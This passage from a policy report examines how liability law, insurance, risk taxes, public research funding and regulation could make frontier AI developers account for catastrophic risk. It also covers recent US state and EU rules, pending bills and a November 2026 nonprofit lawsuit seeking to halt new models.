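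American law would have to change in two ways. First, courts could classify the training and use of advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous" and impose strict liability for it, as they already do for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Victims would then not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil considers this a modest step but thinks courts are unlikely to take it unprompted.

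The change to punitive damages is much larger. They currently require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make this change. Trout (*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, 2024) doubts that the plan would improve safety much even if they did, because developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions.

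Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that doubted the danger would then have to persuade a more concerned insurer to cover it.

### Making rivals pay

A disaster can cost more than one developer can pay but less than the whole industry can. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, all the others should cover the rest. American states use a similar system for insurance companies. When one fails, the surviving companies pay its claims.

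Suppose four developers can each lose $500 billion, and one of them causes a $5 trillion disaster. That developer alone would cover a tenth of the loss, but if all four had to pay, they would cover $2 trillion, or 40%. The developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $500 billion, so its φ would stay at 0.1, but the other three would have a financial reason to stop it or to give it better alignment methods. If the four acted as one, they would spend $3.0 billion on alignment, as in the earlier example of shared research, and leave a risk 2.5 times the social optimum instead of ten times.

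One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Friedman replies that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had paid everything it could, so that company would have as much to lose as it does today. The public already bears the excess, and unlike a rival developer, it has little power to inspect the company's work. But Friedman would consider exceptions for a company close to a safety breakthrough, and a developer that hoped to qualify would have less reason to be careful.

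Friedman's method of dividing the bill is a bigger problem. The formula would charge developers according to their risk, but would estimate that risk from computing power, model size and revenue. These all measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and neither could reduce its share by improving its safeguards.

Pooling liability also has a limit, since four developers with equal ability to pay can together cover a loss only four times as large as one could alone. When a reader suggested dividing liability among a company, its programmers and the system's operator, Weil answered that this would increase the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

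### Insurers retreat

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to Allen's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

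AI developers have little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 0.006% of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster. Insurers fear that a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also can't easily see how their customers use AI, so they struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones.

Insurance exclusions don't reduce a developer's incentive to be careful, because an uninsured developer pays for its own accidents until its money runs out. But they remove an insurer that might inspect the developer's precautions, and they leave less money for victims.

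Allen made four recommendations in September 2026:

- a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reports for routine problems and compulsory reports for severe ones
- a group of federal and state officials to decide how broad the exclusions should be
- a government backstop for catastrophic losses
- licences for independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems against safety standards

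The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. Allen answers that better data would help it develop sooner, and that a backstop costs nothing if nobody needs it. But even an unused backstop could do harm, because companies may take more risk when they expect the government to help. Allen's study was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of verification organisations.

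### The nuclear precedent

The backstop is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which the US Congress passed because private insurers alone would not cover nuclear power plants. Each operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute to a second layer of coverage, and the government backs both layers.

Allen cites a sketch of an AI version of the nuclear scheme by insurers and AI researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. The sketch combines about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $30 billion pool, the two layers would cover 0.6% of a $5 trillion disaster. Government money above that would help the victims but would not raise the developer's φ unless the government charged riskier developers more. The nuclear scheme did a poor job of matching fees to risk.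 According to Trout, the government based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

Price-Anderson also caps what operators owe. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar cap for AI, along with strict liability that falls only on the developer. The cap would keep the risk insurable. The paper argues that it would change little because a company can't pay more than it has, but this is true only of a high cap. If damages were the developer's only loss, a $30 billion cap would cut φ from 0.1 to 0.006 for a company with $500 billion.

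Weil objects that a liability cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe and can require it, so nuclear safety doesn't depend on liability. Nobody yet knows how to do this for advanced AI. Allen notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Officials would therefore find it much harder to certify that a single AI failure had caused a particular set of losses.

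### Can insurance make a developer more careful?

Insurance also creates moral hazard. In a December 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. The potential reduction is greatest for catastrophes that hurt third parties.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate under which one specialised insurer would cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Competing insurers may underprice risks to win customers, but a single insurer has no rival to undercut. The mandate would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which would leave the risk inside the same company.

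*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that this insurer be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for research. Like Friedman's plan, a mutual can draw on at most its members' combined wealth, but it collects some of the money in advance.

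A mutual insurer owned by AI developers might be too lenient with them, or use its standards to keep out new competitors. Its members would have a reason to be strict with each other, because they would share the cost of any accident. But that incentive weakens as the possible disaster grows, because once a loss is large enough to bankrupt all the members, a larger one costs them no more.

Insurers also need some idea of how large the losses could be. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. An earlier scenario,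 involving nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that a bioweapon or a cyberattack would cause damage similar to damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI was involved. They offer this as a reply to the possible objection that AI disasters are too varied and too large for this exercise, and they add that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001. The exercise would be inexpensive and useful, but it would estimate only the basic model's loss L. Insurers also need the probability p₀, about which experts disagree far more.

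### Taxing risk and paying for research

A tax on risk could in principle account for the whole loss from a disaster, including extinction, because the developer would pay before anything happened. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others a Pigouvian tax. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a compulsory fee, based on the risk of disaster, for each large training run, which is close to a Pigouvian tax.

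In the earlier example, a model had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, of which others would bear $4.5 trillion. The fee would be $45 billion if the developer spent nothing on alignment. If it spent the socially optimal $3.9 billion, the risk would fall to 0.02% and the fee to $0.9 billion. The developer would therefore choose the optimum without a regulator telling it how much to spend. The fee for a 1 in a million chance of extinction would be $8.2 billion.

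AI risk is hard to tax because it is hard to measure. Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, points out that every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. If a government could measure those risks in advance, it could refuse to allow the dangerous models instead of taxing them.

Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would also predict the others' answers and would earn a bonus if their own answer proved more common than the group predicted. Experts would earn the most by answering honestly, as long as enough of the others did too. Because developers would still want low fees, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. But even honest experts could disagree widely or all be wrong.

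Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because, as Faivre and Cen note, Congress can often pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. But the proposals they describe have other purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Neither charge would fall if a developer made its models safer, so they give developers no reason to do so.

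Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm its own systems did would undervalue alignment research that makes its rivals' systems safer. Public money can help fund that research. Weil suggests subsidies and prizes for major breakthroughs. Trout would let developers choose the projects and have the government add more money to those with more contributors. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $10 million each, the project would receive $160 million, including $120 million from the government. If one developer gave $40 million, the government would add nothing, because a project that only one company wants probably benefits mainly that company.

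A company could cheat this scheme by splitting its contribution among several apparent donors, and Trout accepts that it would need protection against fraud. A subsidy also makes safety cheaper without making a disaster more expensive for the developer. As in Gan's model, developers might use part of the safety improvement to go faster.

### Rules that apply before an accident

A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a test even if no disaster follows. Rules enforced this way suit harms that nobody could compensate, because they don't depend on the developer being able to pay for a catastrophe or on anyone surviving to sue.

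In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's main objection is that regulators do not know which precautions would make an advanced system safe. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a rule can require a developer to test a model, report accidents and protect its files from theft without saying how to align the model. Weil does not reject such rules, provided that complying with them does not protect a developer from lawsuits.

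California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must follow their plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law with the same reporting deadline. Allen says that New York and Illinois also require outside audits, but that neither licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence.

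Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

The maximum fines differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, delaying a model by a month cost the developer $560 million, so a developer whose own plan called for a delay would lose more by waiting two hours than by paying California's maximum fine. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. At the rate of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 3% would be about $2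 billion. A required month's delay would then cost less than the expected fine if the chance of paying the fine were above 28%.

Requiring companies to publish a plan can have an effect even when the fines are small, because employees, journalists and courts can compare the plan with the company's behaviour. Voluntary promises are weaker. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord of September 2026 will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

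### Bills in December 2026

American lawmakers are considering both more and less liability for developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm from defective designs. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Several state measures would instead reward developers that pass an outside check. Ohio's House Bill 628 would have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm the check covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as hiding a danger from the verifier. The bill was still in committee in early August. California's Senate Bill 813 would also protect certified systems from some lawsuits. Connecticut has passed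 a milder law, which starts a voluntary pilot program in July 2027 and makes a successful check count as evidence in court.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that states would license the verifiers, and that the Ohio and Connecticut measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These safeguards reduce the conflict of interest, but a verifier that depends on a few large clients still has a reason to please them. A verifier would also lose much less from a mistaken approval than the victims would, whereas an insurer would have to pay the claims.

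In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to undergo an outside check every six months and would fine violations up to $1 million a day. A month of violations would cost at most $30 million, far less than the $560 million the delay would cost. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could suspend much of what New York and Illinois have just enacted. Democrats won control of Congress in November and stress the need to regulate AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), so the next Congress may start from a different draft.

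### The lawsuit to stop new models

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Like a regulation, such an order would apply before a catastrophe, so its effect wouldn't depend on what the companies could pay afterwards.

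The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint describes five practices as unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. The complaint also quotes the companies' executives on the dangers of their own technology, much as Anthropic had warned investors that opponents might. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13, and none of the companies had filed a response.

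The nonprofits must show that they themselves have lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm has not happened yet. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time on a threat to its mission. The nonprofits must then persuade a judge that developing a more capable model is unlawful, although no statute directly prohibits it. Even if they win, the order would bind only the companies they sued, and Moonshot is not one of them.
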